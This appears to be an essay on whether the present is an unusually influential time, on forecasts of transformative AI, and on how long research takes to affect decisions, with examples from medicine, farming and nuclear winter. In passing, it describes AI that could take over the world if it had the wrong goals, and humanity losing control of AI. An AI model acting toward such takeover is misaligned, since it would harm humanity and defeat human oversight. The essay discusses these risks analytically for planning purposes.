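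In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) agrees that our position is odd but argues that the surprising part is how early we live. If civilisation has a vast future, it is astonishing to find ourselves among the first 100 billion people. Given that we are, it is not very surprising to be in the most influential century too. If about 10% of those 100 billion people are alive today, being in that century as well is only ten times as surprising as being that early.

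He also gives reasons to expect early times to be influential, whoever lives in them. A small population is easier to wipe out. A civilisation spread across space may have parts that can never affect one another again, so no single disaster could destroy all of it. A civilisation may also eventually develop technology that permanently keeps its risk of extinction close to zero, if more dangerous technology has not destroyed it first. These are guesses about how civilisations develop, but accepting them does not require evidence with a Bayes factor in the millions. Neither does accepting that we are early, because we can observe that directly.

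Someone who still finds it too much of a coincidence that we live at such an influential time could conclude that the future will be short, or that we live in a simulation of an early period. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* also mentions the simulation idea, because our descendants would probably study decisive periods more than others. Neither conclusion supports saving money for later generations. As Shlegeris points out, if money can compound for centuries, the first people able to invest it have far better opportunities than almost everyone who comes after them. A rule against believing that we are exceptional would also forbid believing that we are among those first investors.

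### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's other argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because they have come to know more, and that it will probably keep growing.

MacAskill's main example is the educated European of 1600. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium, and that mice arose spontaneously from piles of straw. They also accepted slavery and the torture of heretics. We would rather they had passed their money on to us than spent it trying to improve the long-run future.

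The comparison is closer for 1970, but MacAskill thinks the same conclusion holds. Nobody had yet worked out the idea of nuclear winter, and the scientific consensus on climate change was only beginning to form. Population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people in them, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. We still have large gaps in our knowledge today, such as how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse and how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. People who fill those gaps should be able to do more good with the same resources.

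Mogensen doubts the evidence that influence has risen over time. MacAskill mostly compares us with earlier people and says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. If only the present stands out, the self-sampling assumption counts against the comparison, just as it counted against the hinge of history. People who live earlier can also affect everyone who comes later, so it is strange to find the later people more influential. MacAskill reaches that conclusion only because he does not count investment, and, as Mogensen argues, his line between spending and investing is unclear.

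Shlegeris accepts that influence is probably rising now, and thinks that the year the first superintelligence is built will matter more than 2020 did. But he doubts that the rise can go on for long. If influence is growing because the risk of extinction is growing, either the risk must eventually fall or humanity will not last much longer. He concludes that the most important decade is probably not this one but could easily be later this century.

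This part of the dispute matters more for research than the calculations about priors do. If knowledge is the main source of influence, someone has to produce it, and the 2019 post suggests that research in social science and moral philosophy may be unusually promising. MacAskill's trend therefore supports slow research, provided the world does not settle the important questions first. The European of 1600 could safely leave artificial intelligence to later generations because nobody would build it for more than three centuries.

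### Comparing only the times we can reach

MacAskill credits Greg Lewis with the objection that other people's influence matters to our decisions only if we can pass resources on to them. A donor today cannot send money back to 1600, and may be unable to preserve it for a million years. MacAskill therefore considers the narrower claim that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years.

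That claim is much less improbable. If a hundred billion people live in that time, the chance of being in the top million is 1 in 100,000, and evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11,000 would raise it to 1 in 10. MacAskill still finds the claim unlikely. He also thinks it is harder to support with specific evidence, because the features that make our time special will probably last for a few centuries, so people living in 2200 may have them too.

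His reply is fair when the choice is between spending money now and leaving it to people in 2200. But research usually has a lag of years or decades. For a fifteen-year study, the comparison is between what people could do with its findings in the 2040s and what they could do before then with a quicker answer. A claim about the next thousand years or evidence that this whole century is important is too coarse for that comparison.

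### Ways in which the present is unusual

MacAskill accepts that two features of the present should make us much more confident that it is influential.

One reason to think we live in such a window now is that we all live on a single planet, so a disaster on Earth could reach everyone. Any given sum of money is also a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in an interstellar civilisation. And we can talk to almost anyone alive without delay, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years.

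MacAskill qualifies this argument. Asteroid strikes are the standard example of a disaster that a second planet would guard against, but the annual chance of such a collision is only about one in a hundred million, and astronomers have already found all the largest asteroids that come near the Earth. Most people who study existential risk worry more about AI that is hostile or indifferent to humanity. Ord estimated in 2020 that existential risk this century was one in six, with almost two-thirds of that from AI. An AI system capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well. Humanity may also stay mostly on Earth for thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread across the solar system could exchange messages within hours, so the period of easy influence may be very long.

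The other unusual feature is the speed of economic growth, which MacAskill considers the best argument for the importance of the present. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even if it grew by only 2% a year, in 10,000 years it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must eventually slow. Rapid progress also makes it more likely that people will discover a technology that determines the future. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

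But growth could stay fast for several centuries, so this does not single out our own lifetimes either. MacAskill adds that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable. Someone who expects the world to stay much the same can safely start a fifty-year project that impatient people have neglected. If technology is changing the world quickly, the project may be useless before it is finished. The same problem affects slow research, and it makes a period of fast growth both more important and harder to prepare for.

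### Whether the danger will pass

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that high risk may show that the stakes are low, although it is often taken as proof that they are high. Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts with a simple model, due to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four centuries' worth if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

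Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century then rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything expected after it. The product is *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is worth less.

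Faster growth does not add much to the value of reducing risk. If the *N*th century from now is worth *N* times as much as this one, and the risk is a constant 20% per century, then a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth only half a century. The cut can be worth more if the risk is high for a while and then drops sharply. Thorstad's figures show its value in centuries when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

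| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

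Thorstad finds little reason to expect such a drop. New technology created the danger, and even more powerful technology is on the way. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they do not explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. If the whole world acted as one country, for example, its government would have twenty times as many citizens to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population. That might make it care twenty times as much about the risk, which is far too small an increase to explain a reduction of that size.

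He gives more weight to an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose. But Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the risks that worry people most come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and the pessimists themselves think they spend far too little. Settling other planets would help mainly with existential risk from natural disasters, which Ord put at one in ten thousand this century.

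The best reply begins with a possibility that Thorstad mentions but deliberately leaves out as too large a question for his paper. AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage every risk. People who think AI is the main danger often expect it to be a danger only once, because humanity will either lose control of it or end up with systems that can detect a new weapon or pathogen before anyone uses it. The lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would be one way to make civilisation this stable, though it could just as well preserve a terrible government.

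The drop does not have to be likely, either. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that, after two dangerous centuries, the risk falls to one in a million per century. In Thorstad's model, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 16,000 centuries if that happened, so its expected value would be about 160 centuries. A critic could answer that nobody can tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance here, and that it is unwise to base large decisions on such guesses. Thorstad has therefore shown that the case for astronomical stakes depends on a claim about the future that its supporters have not established, but he has not shown that the claim is improbable enough to ignore.

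His objection also applies to lock-in. A permanent bad government would matter much less if humanity were likely to die out within a few centuries. But the objection concerns how much a window is worth, not when it will close. Even a tenth of a century of human life is worth a great deal, and research that protects it still has to be done before the window closes.

### How MacAskill's view has moved

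MacAskill's 2020 paper treated the fast growth of the last 250 years as an anomaly that might well be ending. Five years later, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse urged people to prepare for an extreme acceleration of technological progress.

MacAskill's 2025 estimate that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future is also hard to reconcile with a posterior of 1% or less. The expected reductions from this century and all later ones cannot add up to more than the whole variance. If this century accounts for a third, at most two later centuries can be expected to match it, out of the millions he thinks may follow.

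The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. A century could settle a great deal while giving most people little chance to understand or change the outcome, which would make it pivotal but not influential in his sense. However, he argued in 2020 that a delay of a few centuries would lose only a tiny proportion of the value at stake, and that no longer holds if a third of the uncertainty will be resolved by 2100.

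### Forecasts of transformative AI

The evidence that an important window might close within decades comes mostly from forecasts of AI. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance on either side.

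He gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree, so anyone confident of a narrow range would have to assume that most of them were wrong. The experts are also less certain than the single dates associated with them imply. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI to advance very quickly. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matched top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ended after 2050. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord kept his own median at 2038 but said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

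Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems, even if it could hire the world's best researchers to work without those systems. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

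Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. They extrapolated in several ways. A simple projection of how good AI is at choosing research directions pointed to summer 2027, and one based on how much AI speeds up employees' work pointed to mid-2028.

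These methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence, including what employees at AI companies report about their own work. The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions within a year. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported in January that the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence later, to 2034. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but swings of this size suggest that a planner should not rely on the latest median. Ord's figures predate the METR report.

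Some people who take the report seriously are more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues against plans that need more time than that, as well as plans that would fail if the crucial events came later.

### Capabilities and closing dates

None of these forecasts gives the date on which a window closes. Ord compares the arrival of human-level AI to walking up a mountain into a cloud. The mist thickens gradually, so the hikers cannot say exactly when they entered the cloud, though later they can be sure they are above it. He chose his threshold because he expects transformative AI to disrupt plans that have not produced results by then. A superhuman AI researcher is a different milestone, because a company could have one before anything outside the company had changed.

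*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, focuses on the gap between what AI can do and what it changes. The three authors agree that advanced AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. Two of them took a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet. They contrast their view with the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

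Part of the disagreement is about definitions. AI could automate most AI research in 2027 and still take a decade to double the world's rate of technological progress, because equipping laboratories, building factories and convincing regulators takes time. There is also a substantive dispute about whether the gap between these two milestones will last months or decades. The answer depends on how far very capable AI can work around slow human institutions, for instance by running experiments itself or persuading officials to grant exceptions. Past technologies such as electricity are a poor guide to this because they could not plan their own adoption, as very capable AI might.

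If Kapoor and colleagues are right, many windows will stay open well after the capability arrives. A country that takes fifteen years to reorganise its courts around AI can still use a finding that arrives in year ten. But those courts will also take years to adopt the finding, so slow institutional change does not always give researchers more time to spare.

Other windows could close before the capability arrives. A company that will train its most powerful system in 2028 may choose the system's goals and appoint its overseers a year or more earlier. Two countries may become unable to agree to share power once one has a clear lead, even if neither has built superintelligence. Even if transformative AI is forecast for 2038, important windows could close in 2030 or in 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so a pause could move all of those dates.

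The timing argument therefore requires only a credible chance that people's leverage over some important outcome will fall before the research can affect their decisions, which is a much weaker claim than the hinge of history hypothesis. Leverage could fall that soon even if the most influential century is still a thousand years away. Someone could accept MacAskill's posterior of 1% or less that the present is the most influential time ever, and still think there is a 20% chance that the opportunity to shape the first international rules on superintelligence will be gone within ten years.

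We could also live at a very influential time without being in such a window. If leverage will stay high for two centuries, or rise as people learn more, a study with a fifteen-year lag loses little value. So the length of the lag matters as much as the forecast. On Ord's figures from March 2026, research begun that month had about a one in ten chance of coming after transformative AI if its lag was three years, and about an even chance if it was twelve.

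## Why research pays off late and when to start it

Nobody has measured how long macrostrategy research takes to improve a decision. The best evidence about such lags comes from medicine and farming, where it is easier to tell when people began to use a finding.

### The stages of the lag

Research on a large strategic question usually goes through six stages before it does any good.

| Stage | What takes the time | What more people or money can do |
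|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Somebody has to notice the problem and see how to put it | A little, since more people looking makes it likelier that one of them notices |
| Finding an answer | False starts, and steps that depend on earlier steps | A good deal, until only the dependent steps remain |
| Checking it | Criticism, repeated studies, waiting for data | A good deal if there is a test, much less if there is only argument |
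| Winning acceptance | Experts change their minds slowly | Something, mainly by training new experts |
| Reaching a decision-maker | Somebody has to explain the answer, and the decision has to come up | A lot for the explaining, usually nothing for the calendar |
| The decision taking effect | Passing laws, hiring and training staff | Often a great deal |

The embryo-editing commission spent its ten years on the first three stages. The last stage falls outside the payoff lag, but a planner still has to allow time for it if the decision must take effect before the window closes.

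Each researcher added to a project saves less time than the one before. Suppose a question would take one researcher eight years to answer, including three years of steps that must be done in sequence. A team could divide the other five years of work. Two researchers would finish in five and a half years and ten in three and a half, but no team could finish in less than three. AI may eventually speed up the sequential steps too.

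### Lags in medicine

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on time lags in medical research and found that hardly any two had measured the same thing. Three estimates agreed on 17 years, the figure often given for how long research takes to reach patients, but they covered different parts of the process. One of them added up averages from separate studies of different stages, and allowing for the range in just one of those studies gave a total of 17 to 23 years. Only one of the 23 papers followed research all the way into practice. The reviewers suspect that the estimates agree partly because very long lags are hard to trace in old records.

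*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) follows seven treatments and health policies stage by stage, from when a treatment was defined and chosen for testing to when Britain began a national roll-out. The table gives the lags in years for most of these cases, with the phases of human trials added together.

| Case | Discovery to human research | Human research to first review | Review to first policy | Policy to roll-out | Total |
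|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine (antipsychotic drug) | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Amlodipine (heart drug) | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Screening for aneurysms of the aorta | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Passive smoking, leading to bans | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |

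The quickest case, early treatment of schizophrenia, took 18 years, and there the first policy came before the first review of the research.

The slow stage differed from case to case. Companies that stood to profit backed the drugs, which went into use as soon as there was a policy. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, had to wait for trained therapists, and the health service eventually paid to train more. Reviewers assessed the evidence on passive smoking within five years of the first human research, but a policy took another nineteen years.

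Some of the time was useful, because only a large trial could show whether screening did more good than harm. Screening finds some aneurysms that would never have burst, and surgery on those patients puts them at risk without benefiting them. Hanney and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the term "time lag" for delays that served no purpose.

Seven cases are too few for a reliable average, the choice of starting point is partly arbitrary, and all seven succeeded. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, which found that only 25% of prominent laboratory findings with clear medical promise had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. So the typical promising finding took more than 20 years to produce a medical benefit, if it ever did.

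Britain authorised its first Covid vaccine in December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Vaccines had typically taken more than ten years. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) describes four ways to shorten the lag between research and use: spending more, running stages side by side, accepting more risk, and improving procedures such as ethics review. Covid vaccine developers used all four. One company, for example, began testing on people before it had finished its animal studies. Overlapping stages in this way wastes money when the earlier stage fails. Around 90% of vaccine candidates fail, so firms normally wait for each result before paying for the next stage.

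### Lags in farming

Economists have measured the lag between research spending and productivity gains in agriculture. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) summarises a study that compared productivity in 48 American states from 1949 to 2002 with public research spending since 1890. In the best-fitting model, a year's spending had its greatest effect 24 years later. Most of the effect was over after 35 years, and all of it after 50.

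Some farmers benefit much earlier than 24 years, so that figure is not a payoff lag in the sense used here. Breeding and testing a new crop variety takes five to ten years, and its spread from farm to farm can take another five to ten. Hybrid maize took longer. In 1918 Donald Jones suggested a practical way to produce it, farmers in Iowa began planting it in the early 1930s, and it took until about 1960 for nearly all American maize to be hybrid.

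These estimates depend a good deal on the model. Research spending tends to rise steadily, so economists cannot tell from the data which year's spending produced which gain and have to assume a general shape for the lag. Another version of the model put the peak at 13 years, but it fitted the data less well. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, again preferred a 50-year lag, but two of them had worked on the earlier study. An economist quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that private farm research had its strongest effect after 5 to 10 years and public research after 15 to 25. Companies probably choose projects closer to a product, which would explain much of the difference.

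### How far these lags carry over

Research in philosophy and strategy doesn't need clinical trials or seed multiplication before people can use it. If a large donor reads a convincing paper about which risk to work on, grants could change within months. But macrostrategy lacks most of what made the quick medical cases quick. It has no agreed test that could show a sceptic that an answer is right, no company that will profit from the answer, and no regulator whose job is to read the results. When the audience is governments or the public, the talking treatments and smoking bans, which mostly took decades, are probably better comparisons than the drugs.

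Research is also sometimes available long before decision-makers act on it. An essay from the Hewlett Foundation, an American grant-maker, gives the example of food aid. Analysts had spent at least 15 years documenting how American aid distorted food markets in poor countries, and Congress had debated reform for at least ten without making the main changes, so faster research would have achieved little.

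The lag for macrostrategy might therefore be a few years if the audience is a handful of donors or AI companies, and twenty or more if a profession and then a legislature have to accept the idea. These are only guesses by analogy, and the 80,000 Hours estimate of five to ten years falls between them.

### The case of nuclear winter

The theory of nuclear winter reached powerful people quickly. It predicts that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) traces its history from a 1982 paper by Crutzen and Birks, who studied the smoke but did not estimate the cooling. Congress held a hearing that September. In 1983 five scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that a 5,000-megaton war between the superpowers would lower land temperatures to about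 −20°C within a month. Congress held more hearings in 1984 and 1985, and ordered the Pentagon to assess the theory. Footage from Retro Report, a documentary maker, shows President Reagan discussing nuclear winter in February 1985.

The theory had several advantages. Scientists had already studied how nuclear war would affect the ozone layer, the government was already paying for related research, and a large peace movement was ready to listen. Sagan was also famous and promoted the theory in a mass-market magazine.

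But the idea of nuclear winter reached Congress before anyone had checked it properly. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out important feedbacks. Over the next eight years, researchers carried out eleven full studies, many of which found a weaker but usually still serious effect. They still disagree. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that a war between India and Pakistan would barely affect the climate, while most other studies of such a war predicted global effects.

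It is harder to say whether the theory changed any decisions. Sagan wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Reagan used the theory to argue for missile defence, the Soviet government used it to argue that even a limited nuclear war would be a disaster, and the Pentagon concluded that deterrence mattered as much as ever. In the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, a spokesman for the national civil defence agency said the agency had not yet looked into the long-term implications. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the theory significantly affected policy.

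Others give the theory more credit. Rubinson (2014) argues in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and also made an impression in the Soviet Union. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Mikhail Gorbachev had said the theory made him more worried about nuclear war. American scientists also had a link to Gorbachev through a Soviet scientist named Velikhov. They learned only later that Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's advisers, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. But Gorbachev and his advisers already wanted to end the arms race, so he might have made the same decisions without the theory.

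Nuclear winter took about a year to get onto the agenda in Washington, but after more than forty years it is still unclear whether it improved a decision there. Counting only the time until hearings and headlines would badly underestimate how long research takes to improve decisions.

### Ord's advice on timing

Ord's 2014 essay explains why starting as early as possible is right for only some kinds of work on existential risk, even when the lag is long.

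The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a problem is, the less clearly we can see what form it will take, how likely it is, and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may later find that AI was not the most serious risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

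He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Several moderate losses can multiply to a figure like that. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of having picked the right risk, a 50% chance of having picked the right approach to it, and a 60% chance that nobody else would have done the same work, and that better tools would later let her finish in two-thirds of the time. If by waiting she would learn which risk and approach are right and whether others will do the work, her early work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 2/3, or a tenth as much as the same work done later.

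Four considerations favour starting early.

**Course setting** means finding out whether a whole effort is heading the wrong way, and changing its direction. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year of delay adds to the waste. Much macrostrategy research is course setting, so Ord's analysis favours doing it early. Early work is still nearsighted, though, and a wrong answer about priorities could misdirect a whole movement rather than one researcher.

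**Self-improvement** covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. Students take degrees at the start of their careers so that they have longer to use them. Similarly, an organisation benefits for longer if it becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, early on.

**Growth** means using resources now to have more of them later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can do better, because recruits can recruit others. Ord suggests that an extra hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred extra hours later, a gain that would take about 25 years of growth at 20% a year. The gain is much smaller if the movement would have reached the same size anyway, because the extra hour only gets it there sooner. He also warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

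**Serial depth** is the number of steps that have to be done one after another. Research with many such steps has to start early because extra staff cannot make up for lost time. Ord was least sure about this factor, since the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Wheat breeding took longer. Breeders could make only one cross per growing season, however many of them there were, so a new variety took about ten years. In Mexico, Norman Borlaug shortened each step by growing two generations a year, carrying seed between the irrigated coast of Sonora and the cool highlands near Toluca. Alston and colleagues report that this cut the time to about five years.

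Ord guessed that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He therefore advised people to focus on direction, skills and growth for about a decade and leave most research on specific risks until later. Money and political influence are also worth building up early, because people can use them against whichever danger turns out to matter. He allowed some early research on specific risks, but only if it helped with direction, skills or growth, for example by showing whether a risk was real or by winning academic respect for the subject.

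### The advice in hindsight

In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Ord inferred from this that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

His own forecast has hardly changed, and his median for transformative AI is now 2038. On that view his timetable still makes sense, but its first decade ended in 2024, so people should now be moving into specific research. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, there were only about 13 years in total, and most of the time for specific research has gone. A movement growing 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only about 11 times as large in 13.

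Ord was right that it was hard to see far ahead. Today's language models rely on a design published in 2017, so anyone trying in 2014 to make a particular kind of advanced AI safe had to guess what it would be like. But growth proved less dependable than his examples suggest. Effective altruism, the movement he was advising, lost one of its largest sources of money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

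The weak point in Ord's reasoning was planning around a central estimate, because a median of 2040 leaves an even chance that human-level AI comes earlier, perhaps much earlier. A 2014 commenter on his essay pointed out that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, early safety research makes up a larger share of all the work done in time if it arrives in 10. Ord's exceptions leave out this reason to do some specific research immediately for its own sake. Another commenter thought that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, and that people who only talk about doing research will attract others who like to talk.

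In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who was choosing posts to feature on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to reassess the essay by asking whether the community should have spent more of the past decade on growth and less on research. One reader strongly agreed, saying the movement was short of talent and influence and had repeatedly drawn people and money away from successful recruiting. Another thought more investment in growth might have been worthwhile. A third said their answer came largely from thinking that people who expect dangerous AI soon had too much influence on the discussion. Three comments from members of a movement are poor evidence about whether it should have grown faster. Tremlett also grouped all research together, although Ord had recommended research into priorities early and research on specific risks late.

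### Having an answer ready

So far a window has meant an opportunity that exists now and may end. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, describes windows that are closed most of the time and open briefly. Kingdon studied health and transport policy in Washington and concluded that problems, proposals and political events develop largely independently. Specialists spend years refining proposals that nobody in power wants. Then a crisis or a change of government makes officials look for something to do, and the specialists offer what they already have. If nobody has a workable proposal, the opportunity usually passes.

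Slow research can suit a window of this kind better than fast research if it starts early. Suppose an accident makes politicians willing to regulate a technology for six months, and a careful study takes four years. A researcher who begins on the day of the accident will finish three and a half years after the window closes. Starting five years before the accident would leave a year to persuade other experts before the window opens.

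Much of the research behind the Covid vaccines was also years old, though it seemed to take eleven months. Hanney and colleagues note that a team at Oxford had already worked on a vaccine against MERS, a related virus, and had begun to plan for an unknown "Disease X". The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and charities set up in 2017, was also funding work on unknown diseases.

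Some questions also recur, such as the Hewlett Foundation essay's example of whether to pay health workers for the services they provide or for their patients' results. A good study of that question can help whenever a government reforms its health service. Old research can also stay useful because later research builds on it. By Alston and colleagues' count, nearly a quarter of the documented ancestors of Pioneer 2375, a wheat released in 1989, date from before 1920.

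### When stored answers go stale

Research done early can go out of date before it is used. Wheat that resists the local rust fungus stops resisting it when the fungus evolves, so breeders have to keep working just to maintain yields. Economists who study industrial research often assume that knowledge loses about 15% of its value each year, though Alston and colleagues think this is far too fast. At 15% a year, the answer to a strategic question would keep 44% of its value after five years and 20% after ten. A new study half as good would then be worth more than a five-year-old one, if there were time to do it.

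Research done early may also address the wrong question. Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War, and researchers published almost nothing important on it between 1994 and 2006. When the subject revived in 2007, the worry was a war between India and Pakistan with a total yield of little more than one megaton, and the old calculations for a 5,000-megaton war were little help. The new studies estimated an average cooling of 1.25°C lasting for years. Scouras and colleagues knew of no study of a war between the United States and China, or on the Korean peninsula, and recommended that researchers work out such scenarios with defence officials.

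The people and methods stayed useful longer than the results. Brian Toon, one of the five scientists behind the 1983 paper, also led work on the 2007 studies. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement from a Stanford security research centre, lists him as the speaker at an October 2026 lecture on what scientists still do not know. The following month, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) presented papers from a Stockholm workshop on connecting the science with policy. The vaccine teams likewise had a method they could adapt to a new virus, which was more useful than a finished vaccine for a different virus.

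General methods and trained people, like money, are less vulnerable to nearsightedness because they can serve many purposes. But a minister needs a specific proposal to sign. Someone has to draw on those methods and skills to write it once the window opens, and that person needs a salary in the years when no decision is in sight.

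## Weighing a late insight against a closing window

Suppose an insight is useful only if it arrives before some window closes. Its expected value is the good it would do if it came in time, multiplied by the chance that it does:

V = B × P(T > L)

Here B is the benefit, T is the closing date and L is the payoff lag.

Ord reasons this way about his own work. When he started *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he wasn't sure he should, because he thought advanced AI might be too close. There was time, and many people working on the largest risks have since told him the book inspired them. He then assumed it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, and then a year or more for it to reach enough people. Ord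 puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth.

For someone who thought there was an 80% chance of the window closing within five years, the same book would be worth 20 units. If its author could instead write an essay that did its good immediately, the book would have to be five times as valuable as the essay to be the better choice, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's figures.

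Both calculations assume that a late insight is worthless. If people would still read the book after the window closed, and it did a quarter as much good then, the pessimist should value it at 40 units (20 from the chance of being in time, and 20 from the chance of being late, which is a quarter of 80). The book would then have to be 2.5 times as valuable as the essay.

### The shape of the window

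A single probability is enough for one book, but comparing projects with different lags requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest is a constant hazard rate h, which makes the chance that the window is still open after L years e^(−hL). Ord's one-in-five chance of closing over five years corresponds to a hazard of about 4.5% a year, and the pessimist's four in five to about 32%. (The formula applies h continuously, so the chance of closing within a full year is lower than h, at 18% for a rate of 20% and 39% for a rate of 50%.) The table gives the share of an insight's value that survives.

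| Hazard rate | 1-year lag | 3-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 96% | 87% | 80% | 64% |
| 20% | 82% | 55% | 37% | 14% |
| 32% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 61% | 22% | 8% | 1% |

With a constant hazard, how much better the slower of two projects has to be depends only on the difference between their lags. At 32% a year, a project that takes four years longer has to be about 3.6 times as good, whether the choice is between one year and five or between five and nine.

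A firm deadline works differently. Suppose everyone knows that a window will close in exactly ten years, and a study has a lag of five. If people need the insight only for a final decision at the end, such as a vote on a treaty, it keeps all its value. If they could use it every year, as a regulator might when approving new products, they lose five of the ten years of use, and the insight keeps half its value.

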